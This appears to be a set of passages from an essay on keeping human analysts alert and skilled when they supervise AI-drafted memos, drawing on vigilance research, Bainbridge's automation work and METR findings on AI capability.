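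Testing with planted errors has experimental support. In their 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that one remedy for missing rare items did work. People who practiced in short bursts with many targets, and were told each time whether they were right, stayed alert when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into screeners' scans. The department could slip a few false figures into real memos, tell analysts afterwards which ones they had missed, and remove the figures before the memos went any further. This would also give it a running count of the errors people catch, which few employers have.

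People currently seem best suited to the part of the work that involves setting goals and standards. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code 48% to 61% of the time, compared with 36% to 45% for the lead agent's, though being in charge presumably helped the scientist. METR's staff could tell that the AI-designed evaluations weren't good enough to use. But this advantage may not last. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR placed every model clearly below its bar for that task a year ago, and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now borderline above it.

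All of these jobs require knowledge of the subject, arguably more than looking up figures does. The person sampling has to recognise a wrong answer without help, and the person planting realistic errors has to know what real ones look like. A department that moves its analysts from checking to supervising therefore still has Bainbridge's problem of where the next knowledgeable supervisor will come from.

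Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them regular practice on a simulator. The transport department could have each analyst write a few memos a year from scratch and then compare them with the AI system's versions. This would take days, while the system could do the same work in an hour, and a manager looking for savings would probably cut it first. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, might need the largest investment in training.
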